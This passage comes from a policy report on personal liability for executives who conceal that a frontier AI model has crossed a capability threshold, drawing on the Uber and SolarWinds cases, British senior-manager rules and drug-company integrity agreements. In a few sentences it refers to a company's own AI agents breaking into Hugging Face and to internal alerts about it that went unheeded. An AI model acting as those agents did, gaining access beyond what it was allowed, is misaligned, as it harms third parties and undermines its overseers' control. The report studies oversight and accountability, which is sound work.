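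The second conviction was for misprision, which means knowing that someone has committed a federal felony and taking steps to conceal it. The felony was the hackers' break-in. Sullivan claimed that the confidentiality agreements had authorised it retroactively, but McKeown held that access must be authorised when it happens. Prosecutors also had to show that Sullivan knew the crime was punishable by more than a year in prison, which was easy to prove because he had prosecuted the same offence.

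Misprision does not cover hiding that a model has crossed a capability threshold, because training a dangerous model is not a felony. It might not cover an executive who hid a break-in by her company's own AI agents either. Hacking is a crime only if someone intends the unauthorised access, and in an accident like the one at Hugging Face, perhaps no human did. Misprision would fit much better if outsiders stole a dangerous model and the developer paid them to keep quiet.

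Prosecutors had also charged Sullivan with three counts of wire fraud, on the theory that concealing the breach cheated Uber's drivers, who kept paying the company fees. They dropped those counts in July 2022, according to CS Hub's *IOTW* (2022). His convictions therefore concerned what he hid from the FTC and what he did for the hackers, not his failure to inform the 57 million people affected. Uber, not Sullivan, paid the $148 million that settled the states' claims over the breach.

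### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

In December 2020 SolarWinds revealed that hackers had planted malicious code in updates to Orion, a program that companies and government agencies used to manage their networks. The American government later attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Publicnow (2024) describes this as the agency's first case over cybersecurity disclosures to charge an individual executive, and the first to allege intentional or reckless fraud.

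The agency said SolarWinds had misled investors about its security through a "Security Statement" on its website, promotional blog posts and podcasts, and generic risk warnings in its official filings. It also accused the company of playing down the attack. It argued that poor cybersecurity broke the law on internal accounting controls, and that SolarWinds lacked proper procedures for getting information to the people who decided what to disclose.

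In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds* divides his opinion into six rulings, only one of which favoured the SEC. He found the promotional statements too vague to mislead an investor. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, he also found that the company's reports after the attack were not misleading.

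Two of the dismissed claims matter for AI because they concerned a company's systems rather than its statements. Engelmayer held that the law on accounting controls covers financial accounting, so the SEC could not use it to police cybersecurity (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024)). By the same reasoning, it would not cover a developer's capability tests. The claim about disclosure procedures failed because SolarWinds had a system for grading incidents by severity, and two incidents being graded too low did not show that the system was inadequate. OpenAI could make a similar argument about the staff who misread the alert of June 2026.

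Engelmayer allowed the claim about the Security Statement to proceed. SolarWinds had told the public that it enforced strong passwords and limited who could reach sensitive systems, while internal documents described serious failures in both. The SEC alleged that Brown knew of these failures when he approved and promoted the statement. If that was true, Engelmayer wrote, Brown's conduct was "reckless and an extreme departure from standards of ordinary care" (The Stack's *Court sustains fraud charges against SolarWinds CISO over materially misleading security statement*).

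In July 2025 the two sides told the court they had a settlement in principle, but on 20 November the SEC permanently dropped the case, so it never had to prove the allegation. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that the agreement filed in court does not explain what had changed. The SEC's announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says only that the agency was using its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Engelmayer's ruling remains a useful guide, but it does not bind other judges.

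### How the law treats a hidden capability

A developer's safety framework resembles the Security Statement in that it is published on a public website, mainly for customers, but investors can read it too. A promise to "put safety first" would probably be too vague to support a fraud claim, but a statement that a model "did not reach High" would be specific enough if the person who published it had seen results showing that it did. A company therefore reduces its legal risk by promising less, as it does under SB 53.

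In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that an omission breaks the SEC's rule against misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer could therefore be liable if it published a model's biology test results but left out a bad one. It probably would not be liable if it published nothing about the model.

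There is an exception for people who trade. An executive who sells her own shares while hiding news that would lower their price may be guilty of insider trading, a form of fraud, even if she makes no statement about the model. This is because she owes the shareholders a duty to disclose the news or not to trade.

Executives can face prison for lying to investors even if their company is not listed on a stock exchange. Ramesh Balwani helped run Theranos, a private company that exaggerated what its blood tests could do. *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his challenge to his fraud conviction and sentence of nearly 13 years. A jury had convicted him of defrauding both patients and investors. Another jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of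 defrauding patients.

Falsifying records is another well-established crime. In a June 2026 case about a former Twitter employee who sent FBI agents a fake invoice, Justice Elena Kagan said the offence "is relatively easy to prove", according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. The Court overturned his conviction on that count only because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The offence also covers people who alter records because they expect a federal investigation.

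The table applies these rules to an executive who knows that a model has crossed a threshold.

| What she does | Her likely position under federal law |
|---|---|
| Tells nobody, while no federal inquiry is open and nobody is trading the company's shares | Probably no offence |
| Leaves the result out of an answer that the company owes a federal agency | Obstruction, as in Sullivan's case |
| Changes the test record because she expects a federal inquiry | Falsification of records, with up to 20 years in prison |
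| Tells investors that the model is below the threshold | Fraud, if the result would matter to them |
| Sells her own shares without disclosing the result | Insider trading, if the result would affect the price |

The first row is the case that worries people most about AI and that federal law handles worst. The other offences all depend on something besides the danger, such as a question from an agency or a sale of shares. In Sullivan's case, if the FTC had never asked Uber about other breaches, prosecutors would have had no obstruction charge, even though the same people's data would have been stolen.

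Congress could fix part of this problem by having an agency send every frontier developer a standing demand for test results. An executive who withheld a result would then be much closer to Sullivan's position. Congress would have to give the agency legal power to require an answer and make clear that a routine demand counts as a proceeding.

### If a developer sells shares to the public

Selling shares to the public would expose a developer's executives to more liability for silence. Before the sale, the company must file a registration statement that describes its business and its main risks. If the statement leaves out a material fact that the rules require, investors who bought the shares can sue the company, its directors and the officers who signed the statement, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The directors and officers can avoid liability by proving that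 they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was complete.

This is close to the negligence standard that food law lacks, and it puts the burden of proof on the executive. A chief executive who signed without asking for the latest capability results would struggle to show that she had investigated reasonably. After the sale, she and the finance chief would also have to sign the certifications that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires.

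But investors want to know about threats to their money, and crossing a threshold may not be one. News that a model had reached Critical in cybersecurity might delay a launch worth billions, which would certainly be material. It might also raise the share price by showing that the company was ahead of its rivals. A dangerous biology capability that customers never use could matter enormously to the public but barely affect next year's revenue. A person harmed by the model could not sue under these rules unless she had also bought or sold the company's shares.

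Since late 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. No equivalent rule covers dangerous capabilities, so a company that learned in July that its model had crossed a capability threshold might lawfully wait until its next quarterly report to disclose this, or longer if it judged the news immaterial.

### Who was charged and who was not

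Uber admitted that its staff had concealed the breach, and prosecutors agreed not to charge the company. *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, cites the new management's prompt disclosure, its spending on compliance and its cooperation, including in the case against Sullivan. Craig Clark, the lawyer who had helped Sullivan with the agreements, also lost his job, and he testified for the prosecution under a grant of immunity.

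Prosecutors never charged Kalanick. According to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*, Kalanick and Clark had learned of the breach within six hours. Orrick called Kalanick "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why he had not faced charges. The prosecutor declined to answer. One possible reason for not charging Kalanick is that prosecutors could much more easily prove that Sullivan knew what the FTC had asked for, since Sullivan had testified to the agency and approved its paperwork.

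The SEC's staff had also considered action against SolarWinds' finance chief, but the agency sued only Brown and the company. Some of the evidence against Brown came from his own warnings. The SEC quoted an internal presentation in which he wrote that the state of security left the company's critical assets "very vulnerable". A security chief who reads the complaint might conclude that it is safer not to put such warnings in writing.

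Sullivan is a poor example of a scapegoat. He kept the breach from the general counsel and lied to the next chief executive. He argued that telling Kalanick had cleared him, but McKeown dismissed this in a footnote. The claim of scapegoating is more convincing for Brown, who had a part in the misleading statement but did not run the company.

The same thing could easily happen at an AI developer. A law that punishes people for knowingly staying silent will tend to catch those who know most, the evaluators and the head of safety. Under OpenAI's framework, they advise and the chief executive or a designee decides. If the company stayed silent, an investigator would find the scores in the evaluators' files. The chief executive might have seen only a short summary and could say she had not understood it.

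### How security chiefs responded

Orrick received 186 letters before sentencing, at least one signed by more than 50 security chiefs. Many of the letters said the case had frightened people who were only doing their jobs. Orrick was not persuaded, and told the court he was "not sure that they understand what the facts are". The prosecutor said Sullivan had misled his own supporters. Axios reported that the security profession was split.

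Security chiefs were still worried in 2024, when about two-thirds of the 1,600 surveyed by Proofpoint, a security company, said they were concerned about personal liability. It is harder to find out whether they now behave differently. Sullivan's lawyer said the case had pushed companies to "err on the side of disclosure", but he was arguing for a light sentence at the time.

Personal liability can also give a security chief a better argument against a chief executive who wants to keep quiet: "I could go to prison for this." Sullivan told Orrick that he now advised his peers to demand transparency from their companies and to resign if nobody listened. That advice works for someone who can easily find another job, but a junior evaluator whose visa depends on her employer is in a much weaker position. And when a cautious head of safety resigns, the company may replace him with someone more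 compliant.

### Putting the duty on the person who decides

The most direct remedy is for the law to name the decision-maker. British banking rules already require firms to assign responsibilities to named senior managers. Since 2024, New York's financial regulator has required a company's highest-ranking executive and its security chief to sign an annual statement that the company complied with the regulator's cybersecurity rules, or to admit where it did not. A frontier AI law could similarly make the head of safety responsible for passing on accurate results and the chief executive responsible for disclosing them. It should require the person responsible for disclosure to have the power to stop a release, because a company might otherwise appoint someone with a senior title and no authority.

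Security and safety chiefs also need a way to report a problem that the chief executive wants kept quiet. They could have the right to report directly to a board committee and be protected from dismissal without its consent. SB 53 requires companies to pass anonymous staff reports to directors, but only once a quarter, and a head of safety with an urgent result should not have to wait. Direct access to the board would not have stopped Sullivan, who did not want the board to know, but it might have helped the subordinates he told to keep the breach secret.

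If the board does nothing, an employee's last resort is the regulator. Federal law protects staff at listed companies who report securities fraud, and the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Neither the protection nor the reward helps much if the hidden danger is immaterial to investors. SB 53 protects employees who report the danger itself, but it offers no reward and does not shield them from prosecution for their own part in a cover-up.

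An AI law could go further and protect a head of safety who gives the chief executive the result in writing and, if the company misses the disclosure deadline, sends it to the regulator. From then on, only the chief executive could be held liable. Written warnings like Brown's would count in the writer's favour, so safety staff would have a reason to keep writing them. The protection should not cover someone who warns colleagues in private while assuring the public that there is no problem, which is what the SEC accused Brown of doing.

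## British finance and online safety: named managers

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, every British bank has to tell its regulators in advance which executive is responsible for what. If the bank later breaks a rule, investigators can start with the person whose job was to prevent the breach. At Uber and SolarWinds, by contrast, the authorities charged the security chiefs, who, according to the files, knew the most. The British regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry. Parliament created it after the 2008 crisis, when a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

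The Online Safety Act 2023 applies the same idea to a single task, answering demands for information from Ofcom, the British regulator for online services. When Ofcom sends an internet company such a demand, it can make the company name a senior manager. Prosecutors may charge that manager if the company lies or does not answer.

### How a bank assigns responsibility

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets. A firm needs a regulator's approval before appointing someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of compliance. The firm also submits a statement of responsibilities setting out what that person will answer for.

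A bank then combines these statements in a responsibilities map. The FCA's *SYSC 25* (2024) requires the map to list the firm's senior managers and board members and each one's responsibilities. The map should show whether any important task belongs to nobody. Below the senior managers, the firm itself certifies every year that other staff who could cause serious harm are fit for their jobs.

The regulator can penalise a senior manager for the firm's breach if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for the part of the business where the breach occurred, and that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament had first planned to make the manager prove that she took reasonable steps, but it moved the burden to the regulator before the rule took effect. This duty is stricter than Delaware's, under which an honest but careless director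 is not liable, but milder than the rule in *Park*, under which even a careful officer might be guilty.

Managers also owe duties directly to the regulators. One of these, Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, requires them to "disclose appropriately" any information of which the regulator "would reasonably expect notice". Managers have to volunteer this information even if no rule specifically mentions it.

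Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* explains that the test is objective. The FCA considers whether the manager could reasonably have assumed that the information would matter to the regulator, and whether she decided not to report it only after proper enquiry and analysis. Under new guidance, she may keep legally privileged communications confidential but must still report the underlying matter. An AI developer under such a rule could not withhold a test score by discussing it only with its lawyers.

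### Jes Staley's letter

In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about the relationship between its chief executive, Jes Staley, and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays replied in October with a letter that Staley had approved. Outer Temple Chambers' *Henry Reid represents the FCA to uphold landmark decision* quotes the letter as saying that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015".

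The FCA later obtained hundreds of emails between Staley and Epstein. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, and the two were in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles in finance.

Staley challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, an independent court, and lost in June 2025. According to 4 Stone Buildings' *Staley v FCA* (2025), the tribunal's central findings were that both statements were inaccurate, that Staley knew it, and that he acted recklessly in approving the letter. The tribunal also found that he had a clear motive for playing down the friendship and, at the time, no reason to think the emails would come out. It reduced the fine to £1,107,306.92, the figure in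 the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), because Barclays had since refused to release deferred shares he might have received. He did not appeal before the deadline.

Barclays sent the letter, and Staley was at fault for letting it go out uncorrected. An AI executive who approved a misleading letter about a model's test results would be in much the same position. The FCA did not need a criminal conviction, so it did not have to meet the standard of proof that prosecutors failed to meet against HealthSouth's founder.

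The ban may also have mattered more than the fine, because a rich executive can pay £1.1 million and still be barred from running a bank. No government decides who may run an AI developer, so none has a comparable power over these companies.

### Managers who volunteered nothing

Staley's case began with a question from the regulator, but Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of the small investment bank BancTrust, faces a fine mainly for information he did not volunteer. The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2026) imposes £99,600 for failing to disclose an American investigation into him, the 15-month suspension that followed, and the freezing of his bank accounts in Venezuela.

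The FCA accuses Fuenmayor only of negligence. He believed the Venezuelan authorities had frozen the accounts because of his politics, so he thought the matter irrelevant to a British regulator, though his head of compliance had advised him otherwise. When the FCA asked BancTrust about a press article on the subject in January 2023, he helped draft a reply that did not mention the freeze.

The fine is provisional because Fuenmayor has taken the case to the Upper Tribunal. He argues that the fine would breach his freedom of speech and human rights (Coyle, 2026, *BancTrust chief says will challenge UK fine for disclosure failures*). American executives could make a similar argument under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

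Two older cases are closer to the problem of an uncertain crossing. In 2018 the PRA penalised two executives at the London securities arm of the Japanese bank MUFG for not telling it what a New York regulator's action against their group might lead to. The outcome was still uncertain, but the PRA wanted to know early. It also did not accept instructions from the group as an excuse. It expected executives to challenge their parent company and, if necessary, act against its wishes. Charley Loh, whose Chinese parent company urged him to stay silent about burning dehumidifiers, would have had no excuse under this rule either.

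The FCA also fined Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise, £350,000 in 2024. He had waited more than seven months to disclose a tax penalty, and the regulator first heard of it through a media enquiry.

These cases mostly concern a manager's own character or his group's trouble with another regulator. They show that a regulator can enforce a broad duty to volunteer bad news, but they give little guidance on technical dangers. An executive knows whether American investigators have suspended him, but he may honestly not know whether a test score means that a model can help someone make a weapon.

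### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system. The data arrived intact, but the system malfunctioned almost immediately. Online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems, some lasting months. TSB later paid £48.65 million in fines, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *IT migration and outsourcing lessons from the latest SMCR enforcement case*.

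Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer. His statement of responsibilities made him responsible for designing and managing the migration, so nobody could dispute that it was his job. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes how he satisfied himself that the bank was ready. TSB had hired SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's parent, to build and run the system, and SABIS relied in turn on other suppliers. On 5 April, about two weeks before the migration, SABIS wrote that it was confident. Some tests were unfinished, and the suppliers had attached caveats to their own assurances.

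Abarca assured TSB's board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter. He did not attach the letter, and the board never received it. The PRA concluded that parts of the letter were statements of "good intention or expectation" and that he should have investigated further. He did not have SABIS's capabilities formally reassessed, even though services that TSB had already moved had run into trouble.

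The PRA accepted that Abarca had helped to postpone an earlier migration date and had believed that TSB would not go ahead until it was ready, and it did not accuse him of hiding anything. It set the fine at £116,600 and cut it to £81,620 because he settled. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* describes the fine as the first penalty for breaking the conduct rules written specifically for senior managers.

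A manager at an AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an outside firm writes to the head of evaluation before its last tests finish that it expects a model to stay below Critical. She then tells the chief executive that the outside testers have cleared the model. Nobody has lied, and a law against knowing concealment would not apply to her. Under the rule applied to Abarca, she would have to explain why she relied on a forecast and did not pass on the caveats.

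### The crime of causing a bank to fail

Parliament also created a criminal offence in section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. A senior manager can go to prison for up to seven years if she takes, agrees to or does not try to stop a decision that causes her bank to fail. Prosecutors must prove that she knew of the risk of failure and that her conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect of someone in her position.

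Nobody appears to have been prosecuted for the offence of making a decision that causes a bank to fail, which took effect in 2016. Few British banks have failed since then, and a prosecutor would have to show that one decision caused the failure, when a bank usually fails for several reasons at once. An AI offence modelled on this one would apply only after a disaster, so it would not cover an executive who hid a dangerous model that had not yet hurt anyone.

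### Whether the regime works

Investigations have been much more common than penalties. On 27 April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people under the regime, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. A more recent total is hard to find. Published penalties against senior managers are still few, but some are large. The FCA's list of fines for 2025 includes two of more than £1 million against individuals in July, one of them Staley's.

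A low number of penalties could mean that managers behave well or that regulators struggle to prove cases. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the regime, about 95% of responding firms said it had improved individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator. Governments also changed the rules on bankers' pay and bank capital after the crisis, so the effect of naming managers is difficult to isolate.

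After ten years, the British government wants to keep the regime's principle but reduce its paperwork. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026) sets a target, shared with the regulators, of halving the burden. The government concluded that several legal requirements had not improved governance or conduct. Large firms had complained about assessing thousands of people a year, and some respondents called the certificate a formality.

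The government plans to remove annual certification from the statute and let the regulators decide what should replace it. The regulators could also let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval, provided the firms notify the regulators. Detailed rules on statements of responsibilities would move from the Act to the regulators' rulebooks. Most of this needs legislation, which the government promised in April 2026 to introduce when Parliament has time. The regulators published a first set of changes to their own rules that month.

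A minority of respondents feared that weaker certification would reduce accountability below the top level. They may be right, but the complaints suggest that an AI law should start with a few named people at each developer. Covering every evaluator would probably create a lot of paperwork.

### The Online Safety Act's information offences

Ofcom can send an internet company an information notice, a formal demand for information that Ofcom needs to do its job. Under section 103 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, it can require the company to name a senior manager in its reply. The manager must be someone who could reasonably be expected to be in a position to ensure that the company complies with the notice, so the company can't lawfully name a junior employee to take the blame.

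Kangs Solicitors list four ways in which the company can commit an offence:

- It does not comply with the notice. It has a defence if compliance was not reasonably practicable at the time and it has since taken all reasonable steps to comply.
- It gives information that is false in a material respect, knowing this or being reckless about it.
- It encrypts the information in order to stop Ofcom from understanding it.
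- It suppresses, destroys or alters documents in order to keep the facts from Ofcom.

Under section 110, the named manager is guilty if the company commits one of these offences and she "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent it. She has a defence if she did not know the company had named her, if she was not a senior manager when the company gave the false answer, or if she had held the job too briefly to prevent a failure to comply. The maximum sentence for the more serious offences is two years in prison. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* adds that other officers can be liable if the company commits an offence with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect.

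To convict the named manager, prosecutors must prove that the company knew its answer was false or was reckless about it, and that she did too little to prevent the false answer. They do not have to prove that she knew it was false. This would help in a case like HealthSouth's, where the chief executive denied knowing about the fraud. But English courts generally treat a company as knowing only what someone senior in it knows. If a lone evaluator hid a bad result from everyone above him, prosecutors might be unable to convict the company, and then they could not convict the named manager either.

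There appear to be no publicly known prosecutions of named managers. Ofcom mostly relies on fines, which can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers under Online Safety Act*. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring an information notice, and 4chan's lawyer said the company would not pay. A company with no staff or assets in Britain can refuse to name anyone. Refusing would be harder for the leading AI developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have offices in London.

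### Naming managers at an AI developer

A developer would need to name people for three tasks. The table adapts the British rules and is only an illustration.

| Task | Who would be responsible | What reasonable steps would include |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The head of the evaluation team | Running every required test, reading outside testers' caveats, and sending each result above a cut-off to the chief executive and the board |
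| Release, including wide use inside the company | The chief executive, or a deputy with the power to stop it | Reading the results and any dissent first, checking that the promised safeguards work, and recording the reasons for going ahead |
| Notification | The chief executive, together with a compliance officer who can notify the regulator without her permission | Keeping track of the deadline, sending unresolved results as well as clear ones, and correcting mistakes |

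The chief executive and the compliance officer share the last task, giving notice, because the chief executive may gain from a launch that the notice would delay. Each could then blame the other, so the law should hold both fully responsible. If the chief executive overruled the compliance officer, the officer would still have to give notice, as the MUFG executives should have done.

A named manager would also need to be responsible for the systems in which the tests run. OpenAI's leaders did not learn before the Hugging Face break-in what staff had found after the alert of 27 June. With a responsibilities map, an investigator could have identified the manager in charge of the research environment and asked what she had done to make sure that such alerts reached her. She might have had a good answer, but the signs staff had seen in May, like the early trouble at TSB, would have been a reason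 to check.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish a similar map of responsibilities, showing who can stop a project and who can override that person. A developer could publish this map without revealing anything about a model's abilities. The FCA has already published a responsibilities map for its own leaders in its *Senior Managers Regime* (2024).

An AI developer's responsibilities map would have to be updated faster than a bank's. Under the FCA rules, a senior manager's temporary absence generally counts as a significant change only after 12 weeks. OpenAI went from its first public notice about GPT-6 Astra to the rollout in less than four weeks. Under the 12-week rule, a head of evaluation could be on leave for that entire period without the regulator learning who had replaced her.

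The Online Safety Act's design would be easier to introduce than the one used in British finance, because the government would not have to approve anyone's appointment. A regulator could send each developer a quarterly notice asking for all results above a cut-off and the name of the manager responsible for the answer. But a manager can answer every question truthfully and still fail to disclose a danger the regulator did not ask about. A duty like Conduct Rule 4 would cover that case. Breaking it could lead to a fine or a ban, with prison reserved for false answers.

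### Whether personal liability makes managers too defensive

A manager who may have to answer for a decision has a reason to choose the option that is easiest to defend, even if she thinks another is better. The best-known evidence comes from medicine, where Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005), in *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, surveyed 824 doctors in Pennsylvania, a state where malpractice insurance had become very expensive. Of these, 93% said they practised defensively, for example by ordering unnecessary tests, and 42% had cut back on risky procedures or patients.

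Managers report similar behaviour. In *C.Y.A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2019), 950 managers in a public administration described roughly a quarter of their most important recent decisions as defensive. Both studies rely on self-reports, and neither tested a law like the British one.

Personal accountability may also make recruitment harder. Several firms told HM Treasury that candidates from abroad, particularly Americans, were put off by Britain's rules on individual accountability. A developer looking for a head of evaluation has far fewer qualified people to choose from than a bank looking for a head of compliance.

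How much harm defensive behaviour does depends on which option is safest for the manager. A needless notice to a confidential government office mostly wastes a few hours of an official's time, whereas a doctor who orders a needless scan wastes money and may hurt the patient. If notifying is the safest option, some defensiveness serves the law's purpose. The danger is greater in decisions about testing and release, where a manager might avoid a revealing test, collect reassuring letters from consultants, or hold back a useful model because nobody gets punished for delay.

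Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a review should judge how someone made a decision, whatever the outcome. They warn that judging by results produces "the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sick". A reviewer would instead ask whether the manager disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left her critics alone. A manager who had done so could defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

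*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined what happened after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery. It found signs that doctors and hospitals had avoided the sickest patients, who did worse as a result.

Some experimental evidence also supports judging the process. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, found that people made better judgements when they expected to explain how they had reached them, but not when they were held accountable for the outcome. The subjects were students with little at stake, so the result may not apply to an executive with a billion-dollar launch.

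British law already judges managers mainly on process, meaning whether they took reasonable steps and made proper enquiries. Yet the PRA opened its investigation of Abarca because the migration had failed. If the system had worked, probably nobody would have read the letter from SABIS. Managers know this, so they will still worry about outcomes whatever the legal test. Investigators who know that a decision ended badly may also think the earlier warnings were clearer than they were.

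An AI regulator could reduce this problem by reviewing a random sample of decisions not to notify, including those about models that caused no trouble. It would then catch some managers who had been careless but lucky, and it could compare the decisions that went wrong with ordinary ones.

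## Penalties agreed in advance: medicines, pay and bonds

A government and a company can agree in advance how much the company will pay for each breach, whereas British regulators set a manager's fine after an investigation. When a deadline passes under such an agreement, the two sides have little to argue about except whether the company met it and, if not, how late it was. American health officials have put these stipulated penalties into settlements with hospitals and drug makers since the 1990s.

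The best-known of these settlements arose partly from non-disclosure. In July 2012 the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) agreed to pay $3 billion to settle American criminal and civil cases. It pleaded guilty to promoting two antidepressants for unapproved uses and to omitting safety data about Avandia, a diabetes drug, from its reports to the FDA. The settlement included no charges against executives.

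GSK also signed a *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. The agreement, which ran until the end of 2017, set a financial penalty for each kind of breach.

| Breach by GSK | Agreed penalty |
|---|---|
| Having no compliance officer, failing to collect managers' certifications, or failing to report a probable violation of law | $2,500 a day |
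| Refusing the inspector general access to records or sites | $1,500 a day |
| Submitting a false certification | $5,000 each |
| Missing the deadline for a report that officials demand about a manufacturing problem | $10,000 a day |
| Failing to start or finish a recall that officials order | $10,000 a day for each batch |
| Any other breach | $1,000 a day, starting ten days after a warning |

The inspector general could collect a penalty by sending GSK a demand letter. GSK had ten days to correct the breach and pay, or to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The penalty grew each day until GSK corrected the breach. The judge could decide only whether GSK had complied fully and on time and, if it hadn't, how long the breach had lasted. GSK had to prove that it had complied.

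These sums were trivial for GSK. A penalty of $2,500 a day comes to $912,500 a year. The law firm Perkins Coie (2012) noted that GSK's separate plea agreement added penalties of $20,000 a day, but even that is only $7.3 million a year. The serious threat was exclusion, which meant that Medicare and other federal health programmes would stop paying for GSK's products. The inspector general could impose it for a material breach, including failure to report and correct a probable violation.

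The heads of GSK's American business units also had to certify every year that, to the best of their knowledge, their units were complying. Each acknowledged that the certificate would be "relied upon by the United States", and a manager who could not sign had to explain why in writing. But the penalties were badly set. A missing certificate cost $2,500 a day and a false one $5,000 in total, so from the third day a missing certificate cost more than a false one. A manager who lied could still be prosecuted for making a false statement, though not under the agreement.

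### How often the government collects

GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 652 such agreements between July 2005 and July 2017 (*Office of Inspector General's Use of Agreements*, 2018). In that period the inspector general sent 41 letters demanding penalties and collected about $5.4 million. The median demand was $18,000. More than half the money came from one penalty of over $3 million against a hospice company that had not corrected its billing.

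Only five letters cited a false certification. Around 2012 or 2013, the inspector general raised the standard penalty for a false certification from $5,000 to $50,000 to show how seriously it took the offense. Under GSK's agreement, a false certificate could cost the company less than a missing one. With the higher penalty, that would be true only if the missing certificate was more than 20 days late.

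Penalties may be few because most companies complied, as officials told GAO. Leniency may also be a reason, because the officials who monitor the agreements usually ask for missing documents before they demand money. Penalties still appear to be few. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists three payments in 2025, of $1,600, $7,500 and $74,000, and a judge upheld its demand for a penalty from a doctor that April.

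Exclusion was rarer still. The inspector general excluded four of the companies and practices that had signed these agreements, including a national chain of dental clinics that had failed to report serious problems with its care. None of the four was a drug manufacturer. Excluding a company like GSK would hurt patients who need its medicines, and the company knows this. A government that relied on a developer's models would have the same difficulty if it threatened to stop buying them. An AI agreement would therefore need a penalty between a few thousand dollars a day and the loss of all federal business.

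### Putting executives' pay at risk

GSK's agreement did include an intermediate penalty for individuals, called the Executive Financial Recoupment Programme. It put at risk up to three years of bonuses and share awards for GSK's top executives worldwide and its senior vice-presidents and vice-presidents in the United States. The trade magazine MM&M reported that the agreement was the first to contain such a programme.

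An executive could lose this pay for her own significant misconduct. She could also lose it for misconduct by her subordinates, if it was more than an isolated incident and she "knew or should have known" about it. Carelessness is enough under this standard, so a chief executive who never asked for test results could not keep the pay by pleading ignorance.

The programme had two weaknesses. First, a committee of GSK's own senior executives decided whether anyone should lose pay, and the board had to ratify its decisions about the top team. A federal agency could require the committee to review a case but not to act on it. Second, GSK matched every dollar of bonus that executives had to defer. A member of the top team with a $1 million bonus had to defer $250,000 of it for three years, and GSK added another $250,000. If she forfeited the whole $500,000, she lost only $250,000 of her original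 bonus.

Boards sometimes take back large sums. Wells Fargo's board cancelled or recovered about $69 million of former chief executive John Stumpf's pay after staff opened accounts in customers' names without permission. But the board acted only once the scandal was public, and a hidden threshold crossing may never become public.

British bank rules leave less to the board's discretion. Banks must defer at least 40% of senior staff's bonuses and be able to cancel the deferred part if the employee misbehaves or their unit suffers a serious failure of risk management. They must also be able to claw back a bonus for at least seven years after awarding it. In October 2025 the regulators roughly halved the most senior bankers' wait for deferred pay, to four years, because they thought the long wait was making it harder for British banks to recruit.

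Forfeiture is much easier to carry out than clawback. A bank that still holds the shares only has to withhold them, as Barclays did with Jes Staley. To recover money already paid, the bank may have to sue someone who has spent it or paid tax on it.

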